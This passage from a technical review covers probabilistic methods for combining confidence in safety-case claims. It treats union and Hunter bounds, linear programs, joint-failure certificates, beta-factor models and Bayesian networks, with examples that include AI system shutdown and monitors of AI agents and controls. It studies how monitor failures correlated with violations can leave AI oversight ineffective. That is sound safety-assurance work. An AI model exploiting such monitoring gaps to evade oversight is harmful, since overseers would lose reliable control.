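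The paper's example is a hypothetical argument that a developer can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and the emergency shutdown, with illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.43, while subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a guaranteed confidence of only 0.3. The argument also includes a sideclaim that the three steps follow one another without delay. If an assessor gave it a confidence of 0.7, the product would be 0.30 and the guaranteed confidence would be zero, because the doubts would add up to 1.

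For $n$ claims, the guaranteed floor is zero when $\sum d_i \ge 1$, or equivalently when the mean confidence is at most $1 - 1/n$. This threshold is 0.5 for two claims, 0.9 for ten, and 0.99 for a hundred.

| Number of claims | Confidence in each | Product | Guaranteed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.90 |
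| 5 | 0.80 | 0.328 | 0 |

The assurance lost is the confidence given up when a safer rule replaces the independence calculation. For a conjunction, it depends mostly on the total doubt $D = \sum d_i$. Since $1 - d \le e^{-d}$ for every doubt, the product is at most $e^{-D}$, and as long as $D$ is below 1 the assurance lost is at most

$$e^{-D} - (1 - D) \;\le\; D^2/2.$$

For a total doubt of 0.05, summing the doubts therefore gives a confidence at most 0.00125 below the product. The difference is greatest around $D = 1$, where it can approach 0.37. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the sum of doubts as sound but often highly conservative. Compared with the product, it is highly conservative when arguments are long or claims are weak, but the two rules give almost the same result for a handful of strong claims.

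### The price of a guarantee for redundant protections

If five assumptions each hold with probability 0.99, using the bound instead of the product raises the doubt only from about 0.049 to 0.05. The difference is much larger for redundant protections. If two protections each fail 1% of the time, the product gives a joint failure probability of 0.0001, while the upper bound is 0.01. Adding a third protection with the same failure rate lowers the product to 0.000001 but leaves the bound at 0.01, because the bound from marginals alone is the failure probability of the best single protection.

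Most systems combine the two structures, and a single gate in a fault tree can then determine the result. Ferson and colleagues analyse a pump that fills an air tank. A pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full, and a timer triggers an emergency shutdown if the pump has run for 60 seconds. The tank can rupture in three ways: the tank is defective, the relay that powers the pump sticks, or the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of a rupture is about $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ each time the system is used, and the double failure contributes less than 0.05% of this.

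With no assumption about dependence, the probability could be anywhere from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$. At the upper end, the double failure contributes about three quarters of the total. Nearly all the width of the range comes from this one gate, so evidence about dependence would be most useful there. When Ferson and colleagues let the component failure rates vary by 10% to 50% but specified most of the dependences, the range was only $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ to $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$. In this example, not knowing the dependence matters more than not knowing the exact rates.

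### Monitors that earn no guaranteed credit

Let $v$ be the probability of a violation and $f$ the probability that the monitor is in failure, and suppose an assessor knows nothing else about the two events. Without the monitor, every violation goes undetected, with probability $v$. With the monitor, the probability of a missed violation is $P(V \cap F)$, which may be as high as $\min(v, f)$. The reduction that the monitor is guaranteed to provide is therefore

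$$v - \min(v, f) = \max(0,\, v - f),$$

and this is zero whenever $f \ge v$. A monitor that fails at least as often as its assumption earns no guaranteed credit.

No tighter upper bound follows from these two probabilities alone. If $f \ge v$, the monitor could fail on every mission with a violation, and its remaining failures could fall on missions without one, leaving both marginals unchanged. Any smaller upper bound would understate the risk for such a system.

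If a violation occurs on 1% of missions and the monitor fails on 5%, independence would make the probability of an undetected violation 0.0005, so the monitor would remove 95% of the risk. Without independence, the upper bound is 0.01, the same as with no monitor, because the violations may all fall within the 5% of missions on which the monitor fails. Most of the evidence for the 5% figure is also irrelevant to this risk, because in 10,000 missions at least 400 of the 500 monitor failures would occur when there is no violation to detect.

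| Violation rate | Monitor failure | Missed violations by product | Missed violations by bound | Guaranteed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.01 | None |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | None |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.000005 | 0.001 | None |

The last row shows that when engineers improve a component so that its assumption fails on 0.1% of missions instead of 1%, a monitor with a 0.5% failure rate loses all its guaranteed credit, although the system is safer. If an assumption fails once in a million missions, a monitor gets guaranteed credit only if it fails even less often. Adding monitors doesn't help if each fails at least as often as the assumption.

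Knowing that the dependence is positive does not change the upper bound. Evidence of negative dependence would be enough to justify using the product, but a safety case will rarely have good grounds for claiming it.

The monitor may still be excellent. In the table with the least overlap, it catches every violation. It also doesn't have to be independent of the assumption to be useful. With $v = 0.01$ and $f = 0.05$, the monitor at least halves the risk as long as $P(F \mid V)$ is at most 0.5, which is ten times its probability of failing on an average mission. An engineer may find that limit much easier to defend than full independence, but would still need evidence about the two events together.

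### Arguing for independence or starting from the bounds

The usual argument for multiplying the probabilities is that the design keeps the parts separate. If two protections have separate power supplies and sensors and measure different physical quantities, the design has removed many of the ways they could fail together. Ferson and colleagues accept that independence is sometimes clearly warranted, and in the tank example they let the analyst treat a defective tank as independent of the electrical failures.

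However, an argument from separation works by ruling out common causes, so it covers only those that somebody has thought of. The Sandia report's list includes vibration, contamination, humidity, flooding, temperature, fire, and a shared manufacturing history. The unlabelled gaps in training data described in the previous section would not appear on a list like this. Ferson and colleagues also object to analysts' common habit of treating a lack of evidence about dependence as evidence of independence.

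They recommend starting from the bounds and narrowing them as evidence comes in. If the result is too uncertain to support a decision, they consider that a good reason to collect data. They also quote Robert Williamson, who worked on such bounds in the 1980s. He admitted that the bounds can quickly become loose and took this as a sign of how dangerous it is to assume independence just to get a single number.

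This is persuasive as a warning, but bounds alone are a poor guide to design. Suppose one vehicle has two sensors on the same power supply, and another has the same sensors on separate supplies. If each sensor's failure rate is the same in both vehicles, both get the same bound, even though the second is plainly better. A developer who can claim only the bound gets no credit for separating the supplies.

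A project can use both rules within a single fault tree, as Ferson and colleagues do, taking the product where independence is well supported and the bounds elsewhere. The calculation needs care when the same event appears more than once. Suppose two assumptions share a monitor, and the monitor and each assumption fail 1% of the time. Bounding the two kinds of missed violation separately gives at most 1% each, or 2% in total. But a violation can be missed only while the monitor is failing, so the true total cannot exceed 1%. The 2% figure is safe but needlessly high, and rearranging the expression so that the monitor appears only once removes the excess. In large trees with many repeated events, computing the tightest bounds can be impractical, but looser valid bounds still take little computation.

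### Matching the rule to the mechanism

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the formula for combining numbers from what the numbers represent and how the events are related, instead of using a default rule. One of their examples is a pair of computer programs generated for the same task, which pass its tests with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8. If the programs fail independently, at least one passes with probability 0.86 and both fail with probability 0.14. If the stronger program solves every task that the weaker one solves, these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. If their failures overlap as little as possible, they are 1 and 0.

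They then simulated the effect of using the wrong rule, measured by a logarithmic score that is higher when stated probabilities are closer to the true ones. When the weaker program's successes all fell within the stronger one's, the correct rule scored 0.125 bits per round more than a constant guess of one half, while the independence rule scored only 0.038 more than that guess. If the scores represented betting returns, a bettor who assumed independence would have about one four-hundredth as much money after 100 rounds as one who used the correct rule. In a simulation that mixed independent and fully overlapping cases, assuming full overlap lowered the score by 0.017 bits and assuming independence lowered it by 0.024. However, the score penalises errors in both directions, whereas for a safety assessor underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it.

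Tammet and colleagues also point out that rules with different outputs can lead to the same decision. In the monitor example, the product gives 0.0005 and the bound gives 0.01. The system passes under both rules if the acceptable limit is 0.02, and fails under both if it is 0.0001. The project has to settle the question of dependence only if the limit falls between the two figures, such as at 0.001.

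When engineers can identify what two parts share, they can get a better estimate than either rule gives. Tammet and colleagues consider two chains of reasoning that rest partly on the same uncertain premises. If the chains hold with probabilities $c_1$ and $c_2$, the shared premises hold with probability $s$, and all premises are independent, then both chains hold with probability $c_1 c_2 / s$. The same formula applies to protections with a shared component. Suppose two protections each work 99% of the time, and both need a power supply that works 99.5% of the time. They both work with probability $0.99^2 / 0.995 \approx 0.985$, so they both fail with probability about 0.005. This is fifty times the product of their failure probabilities, 0.0001, and half the upper bound, 0.01.

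With three or more chains, the calculation must track which premises each chain uses. In one simulation by Tammet and colleagues, a middle chain shared one premise with each of its neighbours. The exact probability that at least one chain held was 0.898. Combining the chains two at a time gave 0.832, because the first step reduced two chains to a single number and lost the record of what they shared with the third. All these experiments assume the mechanism is known, and Tammet and colleagues leave open how to infer it from data.

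### R-BED's default for dependent controls

By contrast, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system for use, requires evidence before treating controls as independent. These controls are safeguards outside the model, such as a server-side limit on refunds. If two controls fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, *R-BED* puts the probability that both fail between 0 and 0.1, whereas multiplying the two would give 0.02. The decision-maker receives either an upper bound on any residual risk or an explicit statement that no estimate is possible.

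The probabilities may be multiplied only with evidence of separate code, data, vendors and failure causes. Separate vendors are weak evidence, because in the 18,000-mission experiment a model from another vendor still failed on 87% of the missions where the first model failed. Srivastava also treats two controls as possibly correlated unless a test with both degraded shows otherwise.

The choice of default strongly affects how much testing a project needs. Srivastava uses the standard result that $n$ independent trials without a failure give an upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Showing that a control fails at most 1% of the time takes 299 clean trials. If two controls each pass such a test and are independent, 598 trials support a joint failure probability of 0.0001, though the combined confidence in the two limits may be as low as 90%. Without independence,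 one of the controls would have to reach 0.0001 on its own, which takes 29,956 clean trials.

Srivastava admits that the bounds are wide, and an invented example in the paper shows how careless bounding can hide the value of monitoring. In the example, monitoring reduces the expected loss over 100,000 sessions by between 252 and 6,912 units of currency. Bounding the losses with and without monitoring separately, and then subtracting, gives a range of −7,976 to 11,576 for the reduction, which implies that monitoring might increase the loss. This range is too wide because it allows a high underlying failure rate in one calculation and a low one in the other, although both describe the same system.

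R-BED has not been independently validated. Its default is most useful for redundant controls, where wrongly assuming independence does the most damage. The test with both controls degraded would also have to be large enough to limit their joint failure probability. If both controls face the same 149 trials, drawn from normal operation, and never fail together, Srivastava's formula limits that probability to 0.02. Multiplying the failure probabilities of controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time gives the same figure, but the trials would let the engineers reach it without assuming independence.

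## Tighter bounds from measured joint failures

Testing two controls in the same trials helps bound the probability that both fail. A safety case with a dozen assumptions and monitors has thousands of possible combinations of failures, too many to measure individually. But counting joint failures for a few pairs rules out many of the joint distributions consistent with the individual failure probabilities, and engineers can calculate the best and worst cases among those that remain.

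### Boole's problem as a linear program

In 1854 George Boole asked what the probabilities of some events imply about the probability of another event built from them. Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 that linear programming can answer this question. It finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum while holding other weighted sums to given values. Standard software solves such problems.

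With three assumptions, every mission falls into one of eight cells, depending on which assumptions are violated. Let $x_{110}$ be the probability that the first two are violated and the third holds, and name the other cells in the same way. If the violation rates are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the greatest possible doubt that all three assumptions hold is the solution of

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & 1 - x_{000} \\
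\text{subject to}\quad & x_{100} + x_{110} + x_{101} + x_{111} = v_1 \\
& x_{010} + x_{110} + x_{011} + x_{111} = v_2 \\
& x_{001} + x_{101} + x_{011} + x_{111} = v_3 \\
& \text{all eight cells add up to 1, and none is negative.}
\end{aligned}
$$

With only these constraints, the program returns the Fréchet bounds. Each measured joint failure adds another constraint. For example, if the first two assumptions fail together with probability $v_{12}$, the new constraint is $x_{110} + x_{111} = v_{12}$. For three redundant protections, the danger is that all of them fail, so the quantity to maximise is $x_{111}$.

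Every solution to the program is a complete joint distribution, so some possible system has exactly the doubt that the program computes, and a tighter bound requires more information.

### The Hunter bound

Suppose each of the three violations has probability 0.05 and each pair occurs together with probability 0.01. Write $t$ for $x_{111}$. The pair constraints give each cell with exactly two violations a probability of $0.01 - t$, and the marginals then give each cell with exactly one violation $0.03 + t$. The doubt is

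$$3(0.03 + t) + 3(0.01 - t) + t = 0.12 + t.$$

Since $t$ cannot exceed 0.01, the doubt lies between 0.12 and 0.13, while the union bound (the sum of doubts) is 0.15. The doubt reaches 0.13 when every mission with two violations also has the third.

The Hunter bound gives the same 0.13 without a linear program:

$$P(V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_n) \;\le\; \sum_i P(V_i) \;-\; \sum_{(i,j) \in T} P(V_i \cap V_j).$$

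If each event is a point and each pair is a line between two points, the pairs in $T$ form a tree, which connects all $n$ points with $n-1$ lines and no loops. A mission with $k$ violations adds $k$ to the first sum, and the pairs in $T$ subtract at most $k-1$, because a tree has at most $k-1$ lines among any $k$ points. The bound holds because every mission with a violation is still counted at least once. The tree whose pairs have the largest total joint probability gives the tightest bound.

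For three events, the tree has two lines, so the bound is $0.15 - 0.02 = 0.13$. Subtracting all three pairs gives 0.12, which is the lowest possible doubt and so is unsafe as an upper bound. With four or more events, the full linear program sometimes gives a tighter bound than the Hunter bound.

Measuring joint failures of pairs tightens the bound much more when the protections are redundant. If the three events are failures of such protections, the marginal probabilities alone allow all three to fail together with probability up to 0.05. The pair measurements lower this limit to 0.01.

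### Adding non-negative dependence

Engineers may also have grounds to rule out negative dependence, for instance because bad weather affects every sensor. For two assumptions, the product is then a valid floor. For three, Bhardwaj and colleagues give the difference as

$$P(\text{all hold}) - p_1 p_2 p_3 = \mathrm{Cov}(h_1, h_2 h_3) + p_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_2, h_3),$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if assumption $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probability that it holds. The first covariance compares one assumption with the other two jointly, so checking each pair is again not enough. If every pair is exactly independent but two violations always bring the third, the doubt is 0.145, while the product gives 0.1426.

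The table shows the effect of each kind of information in the example:

| What engineers know besides the three rates of 0.05 | Highest doubt that all hold | Highest probability that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Each pair is non-negatively dependent | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| Each assumption is also non-negatively dependent on the other two jointly | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| Each pair fails together with probability 0.01 | 0.130 | 0.010 |
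| The same, and the dependence between any two stays non-negative when the third holds | 0.128 | 0.008 |

The last row uses $P(\text{all hold}) \ge 0.91^2/0.95$, where 0.91 is the probability that a given pair of assumptions both hold. Once the pairs are measured, the extra assumption lowers the doubt by less than 0.002, which is hardly worth defending it for. The extra assumption is more useful without pair measurements, but the last column shows that it never replaces those measurements for redundant protections.

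### A certificate from measured frequencies

Measured frequencies are only estimates of probabilities. The certificate that Bhardwaj and colleagues published in August 2026 allows for this error. They tested it on 717 missions from the same campaign as their 18,000-mission experiment, with four workers running the same model side by side. The certificate gives a floor for the probability that all four meet their requirements, in four steps:

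1. Count how often each worker succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together. Four workers and six pairs give ten frequencies.
2. Put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each frequency. This standard interval contains every underlying probability that is reasonably compatible with the count.
3. Correct for using several intervals. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, make each one wide enough to have at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong. By the sum of doubts, the chance that any of them is wrong is then at most 5%.
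4. Solve a linear program with sixteen cells, letting each measured quantity take any value in its interval, and minimise the probability that all four workers succeed.

If all the intervals contain the true values, the true joint distribution is one of the candidates, so the minimum cannot exceed the true probability.

The certified floor was 0.2455 with ten frequencies. Including how often each of the four groups of three workers succeeded together raised it to 0.4116. All four workers succeeded on 53.28% of the missions.

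Most of the gap between the floor and the observed rate comes from sampling error. If the ten frequencies were exact, the probability would have to lie between 0.5077 and 0.5565, so the unmeasured dependence costs only about 0.025. The intervals cost another 0.26. One inequality that gives a floor from pairs is

$$P(\text{all four}) \ge P(S_1 \cap S_2) + P(S_1 \cap S_3) + P(S_1 \cap S_4) - 2P(S_1),$$

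where $S_i$ is the success of worker $i$. Each interval extends about 0.05 either side of its estimate, and the inequality adds up five such errors. Frequencies for three workers allow inequalities that give the errors less total weight. They also narrow the range for exact frequencies to between 0.5272 and 0.5342.

The certificate was not needed for the test data, because all four workers ran on every mission. Counting the 382 missions on which all four succeeded gives a 95% lower limit of about 0.50. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this direct count whenever the complete system has run. Their certificate is for projects that have tested parts together but never the whole system. Their software uses the certificate by default because failing to report a full-system run only weakens the lower limit, whereas wrongly claiming one makes the guarantee invalid.

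Measuring more quantities can also loosen the bound, because splitting the 5% more ways widens every interval. If the split is fixed in advance for the largest set of measurements planned, adding frequencies can never lower the floor. Fixing it this way slightly lowered the floor for ten frequencies, to 0.2357.

The certificate assumes that missions are independent of one another. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for runs of similar outcomes and found little sign of them. Cutting the effective number of missions by a third, more than their data called for, lowered the floor from 0.4116 to 0.3847. The number of cells is a more serious limitation because it doubles with every component, so a system of fifty components would have about $10^{15}$ cells.

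### The three-layer agent example

The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) applies bounds of this kind to an agent built on a language model. Its example is a robot in an elderly-care home that has to visit three residents and bring them water if needed. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the user's intent and the home's rules. The second checks that the robot is in conditions it is certified for, and the third enforces physical limits such as speed and force. The robot counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold.

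In this illustration, the three layers hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Their failure probabilities add up to 0.23, so the probability that all three hold is at least 0.770. If the layers were independent, it would be 0.787. If the second layer's probability drops to 0.75, the lower bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

Bensalem and colleagues then suppose that each pair of layers fails together with probability 0.02. They add all three pair probabilities to 0.770 and present the result, 0.830, as a lower bound. It is in fact an upper bound, because it leaves out the probability $t$ that all three fail. The correct expression is

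$$P(\text{safe}) = 0.770 + 0.06 - t.$$

With $t = 0.004$, the paper's exact calculation gives 0.826, which is below its supposed lower bound, so that bound is wrong. The valid lower bound from these pairs is the Hunter bound, $1 - 0.23 + 0.04 = 0.81$.

They also calculate the probability of safety as a chain of conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(U)\,P(O \mid U)\,P(F \mid U \cap O) = 0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857.$$

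Here $U$, $O$ and $F$ are the events that the first, second and third guarantees hold. The chain rule is exact for any dependence, but the conditional probabilities used here are inconsistent with the pair probabilities. The first two layers fail together 2% of the time, so both hold with probability $1 - 0.05 - 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.87$. The conditional probabilities imply $0.95 \times 0.94 = 0.893$, which would require the two layers to fail together 4.3% of the time, and the second to fail in 86% of the cases where the first fails. Under the stated marginals and pair probabilities, the probability that all three guarantees hold must lie between 0.81 and 0.83, so 0.857 is not possible for this system.

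The figures were only illustrations, and their inconsistency does not affect the chain rule. But it shows why a safety case should check its joint inputs with the linear program, because the marginals, pair probabilities and conditional probabilities here all look reasonable when read separately. If no set of cell probabilities satisfies all the constraints, the program has no solution, which means at least one estimate is wrong.

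Bensalem and colleagues also warn that a higher rate of joint failure raises their bound while the true risk increases. But if a system needs every layer and each layer's own failure rate stays fixed, more joint failure lowers the true risk. The warning would be correct if the layers backed one another up, or if the shared weakness also made each layer fail more often.

### Probability boxes

Engineers may know only the range and average of some quantities in a risk calculation, such as the size of a sensor error or the cost of an accident. A probability box bounds the distribution of such a quantity with two curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is at or below each value.

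*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, June 2026) combines these boxes when the dependence between them is unknown. In the paper's example, an inspector must decide how many animals in an imported herd to test for a disease. The infection probability lies between 0.0002 and 0.0032, with a median of 0.0016, and an outbreak would cost between 5 and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million.

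The method first cuts each probability box into slices of known probability. Cutting at the median, for example, puts half the probability on infection rates up to 0.0016 and half on higher rates. Cutting the cost into a lower and an upper half as well gives four cells, each with a probability of 0.25 if infection rate and cost are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the cell with high infection and high cost can have any probability from 0 to 0.5, as long as each half still has a total probability of 0.5. The method then finds the lowest and highest possible loss within each cell. Finally, a linear program distributes probability over the cells to maximize or minimize the probability of a loss above a chosen threshold.

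Iskandar divided each of four uncertain inputs, including the test's sensitivity and specificity, into twenty slices, which gave 160,000 cells. He then compared eleven scenarios with different assumptions about dependence. The choice of assumption materially changed the bounds on the loss and the estimates of extreme losses. Analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

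Leaving the dependence open could only keep the range the same or widen it, because independence is one of the joint distributions the linear program covers. The useful finding is that the range widened enough to matter in a realistic decision. The program computes the worst case separately for each threshold, so the joint distribution that makes a loss of 5 million most likely may differ from the one that makes a loss of 15 million most likely.

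### Separate datasets

Teams that have tested each component separately can still tighten part of the calculation. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) considers a design that must meet several criteria, each with its own dataset. The individual risk is the probability that the design violates a given criterion, and the joint risk is the probability that it violates at least one. Scenario theory estimates these risks from the same data used to choose the design, by counting the observations whose removal would change the design. A design that depends on many individual observations is more likely to fail on new ones.

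The simplest approach is to put an upper limit on each risk and add up the limits. This allows for every risk being near its limit at once, which would require all the datasets to be misleading in the same direction. Garatti and colleagues derive a region for all the risks together that excludes such cases.

Suppose that, in a fixed design, two criteria each pass 299 separate trials without a violation. If engineers bound each risk separately and want 95% confidence that both limits hold, each risk is at most about 1.2% and the joint risk is at most 2.5%. But if the two risks added up to more than 1%, the chance that both datasets would have no violations would be below 5%, so considering the datasets together limits the joint risk to about 1%.

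This improvement comes entirely from the statistics of the tests. It requires every observation to be an independent draw from the same conditions, within and across the datasets. Separate datasets still don't show how often redundant protections fail together.

### What joint data cost

Measuring whether parts fail together requires running them on the same missions, recording what each one did, and establishing afterwards whether each assumption was violated. For the underwater vehicle, that last step would mean measuring its true distance to the pipeline by some other method. But once every part runs on every mission, the same recordings provide joint failure data for every pair and triple of parts.

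The number of missions needed depends on how rare the joint failures are. By Srivastava's formula, a project needs 2,995 missions without a joint failure to show that a violation and its monitor's failure coincide on at most 0.1% of missions. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the project has only about a 22% chance of completing that many without one.

The earlier example with three violations shows how much data the pair measurements need before they help. Suppose the observed rates are exactly 0.05 for each violation and 0.01 for each pair. Using the same intervals and correction as the certificate, the upper limits on the doubt are approximately:

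| Missions | Using violation rates only | Using rates and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.153 |
| No sampling error | 0.150 | 0.130 |

After 1,000 missions, widening the intervals to cover six quantities instead of three cancels almost all the benefit. A project with few missions should therefore measure only the pairs it expects to matter most. Six assumptions form fifteen pairs, but a tree for the Hunter bound needs only five. The engineers have to choose these five before looking at the data, or correct for all fifteen.

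These limits also hold only if the project fixes the number of missions in advance. A team that keeps testing until the result looks good will overstate its confidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a whole-system test that remains valid whenever the team stops. The test starts with a score of 1 and, after each mission, multiplies it by $1 + \lambda(y - p_0)$, where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $p_0$ is the success rate to beat and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each result counts. If the chance of success never exceeds $p_0$, whatever happened on earlier missions, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. They simulated 8,000 sequences of 500 missions at exactly $p_0 = 0.8$, and at most 4.71% of the sequences reached 20.

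Once the score reaches 20, the system keeps its certificate, even through 340 consecutive failures in one test. This is statistically correct because the certificate is based on the earlier missions, but a project relying on it would still trust a system that had stopped working. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their certificates to the mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents in the test. Bensalem and colleagues likewise require new estimates whenever the language model changes.

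Joint failure data can become outdated even if the individual violation rates stay the same. Suppose the three violations in the example coincided mainly because of murky water, and the system moves to a coast where they have unrelated causes. Each still has probability 0.05, but each pair now occurs together with probability 0.0025. The doubt is then between 0.1425 and 0.145, while the upper bound from the old pair data is still 0.13. With redundant protections, the danger is that a new shared cause makes them fail together more often. Tracking each part's failure rate would reveal neither change, so the project has to keep counting joint failures in operation.

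## Modelling the dependence: common causes, Bayesian networks and copulas

A bound has to allow for every joint distribution that fits the measurements, including implausible ones. An engineer who knows why parts fail together can instead model the dependence and calculate a single joint probability. That probability is only as accurate as the model. The simplest models describe the dependence with one number.

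### The beta-factor model

Suppose a system has several redundant parts, which reliability engineers call channels. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures has a shared cause that disables every channel, and that the other failures are independent. If one channel fails at rate $\lambda$, then

$$\lambda_{\text{common}} = \beta\lambda, \qquad \lambda_{\text{independent}} = (1-\beta)\lambda.$$

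For two channels that each fail with probability $p$ on a mission, this gives approximately

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, both channels fail with probability 0.0006. If they failed independently, the probability would be 0.0001, and the upper bound is 0.01. Most of the 0.0006 comes from the common-cause term $\beta p = 0.0005$, which stays the same however many channels the engineers add. Redundancy can therefore reduce the failure probability by a factor of at most $1/\beta$, which is 20 here.

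The model can also describe an assumption and its monitor if $\beta$ is the fraction of violations whose cause also disables the monitor. The probability of a missed violation is then about $\beta v + (1-\beta)vf$. With $v = 0.01$, $f = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.00145, nearly three times the product $vf$.

### How IEC 61508 scores the fraction

*A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) calls this the best-known and most widely used model of common-cause failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for choosing $\beta$. The version in a draft by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997) works as follows.

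Engineers answer questions about the design, such as whether the channels' cables run separately and whether different people maintain each channel. Each yes earns points in column X, column Y or both. Column X is for measures that work better when the system runs frequent diagnostic tests, and column Y is for the rest. Frequent tests help because a shared cause may not disable all channels at the same moment. If heat stops one channel half an hour before the other, a test can detect the first failure and the system can shut down before the second.

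The engineers then calculate two scores:

$$S = X + Y, \qquad S_D = X(Z+1) + Y.$$

$Z$ ranges from 0 to 2 and rises with the coverage and frequency of the diagnostic tests. A table converts $S$ into $\beta$, the fraction for failures the tests cannot detect, and $S_D$ into $\beta_D$, the fraction for failures they can detect. Higher scores give lower fractions. The total rate of dangerous common-cause failures is $\lambda_{DU}\beta + \lambda_{DD}\beta_D$, where $\lambda_{DU}$ and $\lambda_{DD}$ are one channel's rates of undetectable and detectable dangerous failures.

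Two sensors that work on different physical principles (7.5 points in X), have separate cables (1 in X, 2 in Y) and have passed tests for all relevant environmental influences (10 each in X and Y) give $S = 30.5$. If tests with at least 99% coverage run more often than every two hours, $Z = 2$ and $S_D = 67.5$.

IEC states that it knew of no data on hardware common-cause failures for calibrating the method, so these weights rest on engineering judgement. The 2010 edition has 37 questions, and Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no stated basis for the values assigned to them. They propose 33 more questions, mostly about human factors and programmable controllers, and a ceiling on $\beta$ of 10%, 20% or 30% depending on the company's safety culture. These ceilings also come from judgement and experience.

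The method covers only hardware. IEC considered it impracticable to model software failures this way and warned against using the result as an overall failure rate. Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*, a summary of the later edition, also describes it as a method for hardware-related failures. Two perception networks could therefore score well even if their training data had the same gap.

Multiplying $\beta$ by the failure rate also assumes that common-cause failures become rarer as the channels become more reliable. IEC calls the justification for such a link tenuous, but reports that the two are correlated in practice, perhaps because unreliable equipment needs more maintenance, which gives people more chances to make mistakes. The assumption can fail when an improvement to the channels doesn't affect the common cause. Suppose murky water disables both channels on 0.05% of missions,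 and each channel fails on 1% of missions, so $\beta$ is 5%. If better electronics halve each channel's failure rate but the water disables both channels as often as before, $\beta$ rises to 10%. An engineer who still uses 5% will underestimate joint failures by half.

### A network for software testing

A Bayesian network can represent several causes at once. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows run from each node to those that depend directly on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any overall outcome, so the network defines a complete joint distribution.

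A network usually needs far fewer numbers than a full list of joint probabilities. The full list for the six assumptions and six monitors of the pipeline mission needed 4,095. If the only source of dependence is whether the water is murky, the network needs 25, one for the water and two for each of the twelve events. To use this smaller network, the engineers must assume that the events are independent once the state of the water is known. Every missing arrow in a network is an independence assumption of this kind.

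Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a network to analyse software testing. The test oracle is whatever decides if a test result is right. Engineers derive both the software and the oracle from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can produce a wrong program and an oracle that accepts it. An incorrect system corresponds to a violation, and a wrong oracle to a monitor failure. The inputs are:

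| | If the specification is correct | If it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 99% | 1% |
| The system is correct | 99% | 50% |
| The specification is highly testable | 95% | 20% |
| The oracle is correct, given high testability | 99% | 2% |
| The oracle is correct, given low testability | 70% | 1% |

On these figures, the oracle is wrong 3.4% of the time overall, but 35% of the time when the system is incorrect. Learning that the system is incorrect raises the probability of a faulty specification from 1% to 34%, and a faulty specification nearly always produces a wrong oracle.

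Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system passes its tests with probability 33.07%. If engineers first check the specification and start testing only when its testability is high, the probability falls to 13.33%. The check rejects 80% of incorrect specifications, so an incorrect system is tested against a wrong oracle only 10% of the time. The probability that a system is correct after passing its tests rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, because the inputs already imply that 98.5% of systems are correct before testing.

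The published tables do not reproduce the two acceptance figures. They give an incorrect system a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is wrong, which leads to acceptance probabilities of 13.7% without the check and 7.6% with it. The reported figures require a chance of about 86%. The check reduces acceptance by 45% under the published tables and by 60% under the reported figures, but changing this one table entry from 30% to about 86% more than doubles the risk that the network is meant to estimate.

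Bloomfield and Rushby say that the inputs to their network were "plucked from the air" and are not realistic. They value the network for "what if" questions about how the parts affect one another. They recommend it for argument steps with complex dependencies, and simpler default rules elsewhere. They also note that software cannot derive the network from the safety argument, because the argument does not record these dependencies, so someone has to work them out.

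### Two lines of evidence

Developers can support one claim with two separate lines of evidence, so that the claim still has support if one is flawed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that such diverse arguments might give more confidence than its example, in which every subclaim had to be true. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study how much confidence a second line adds.

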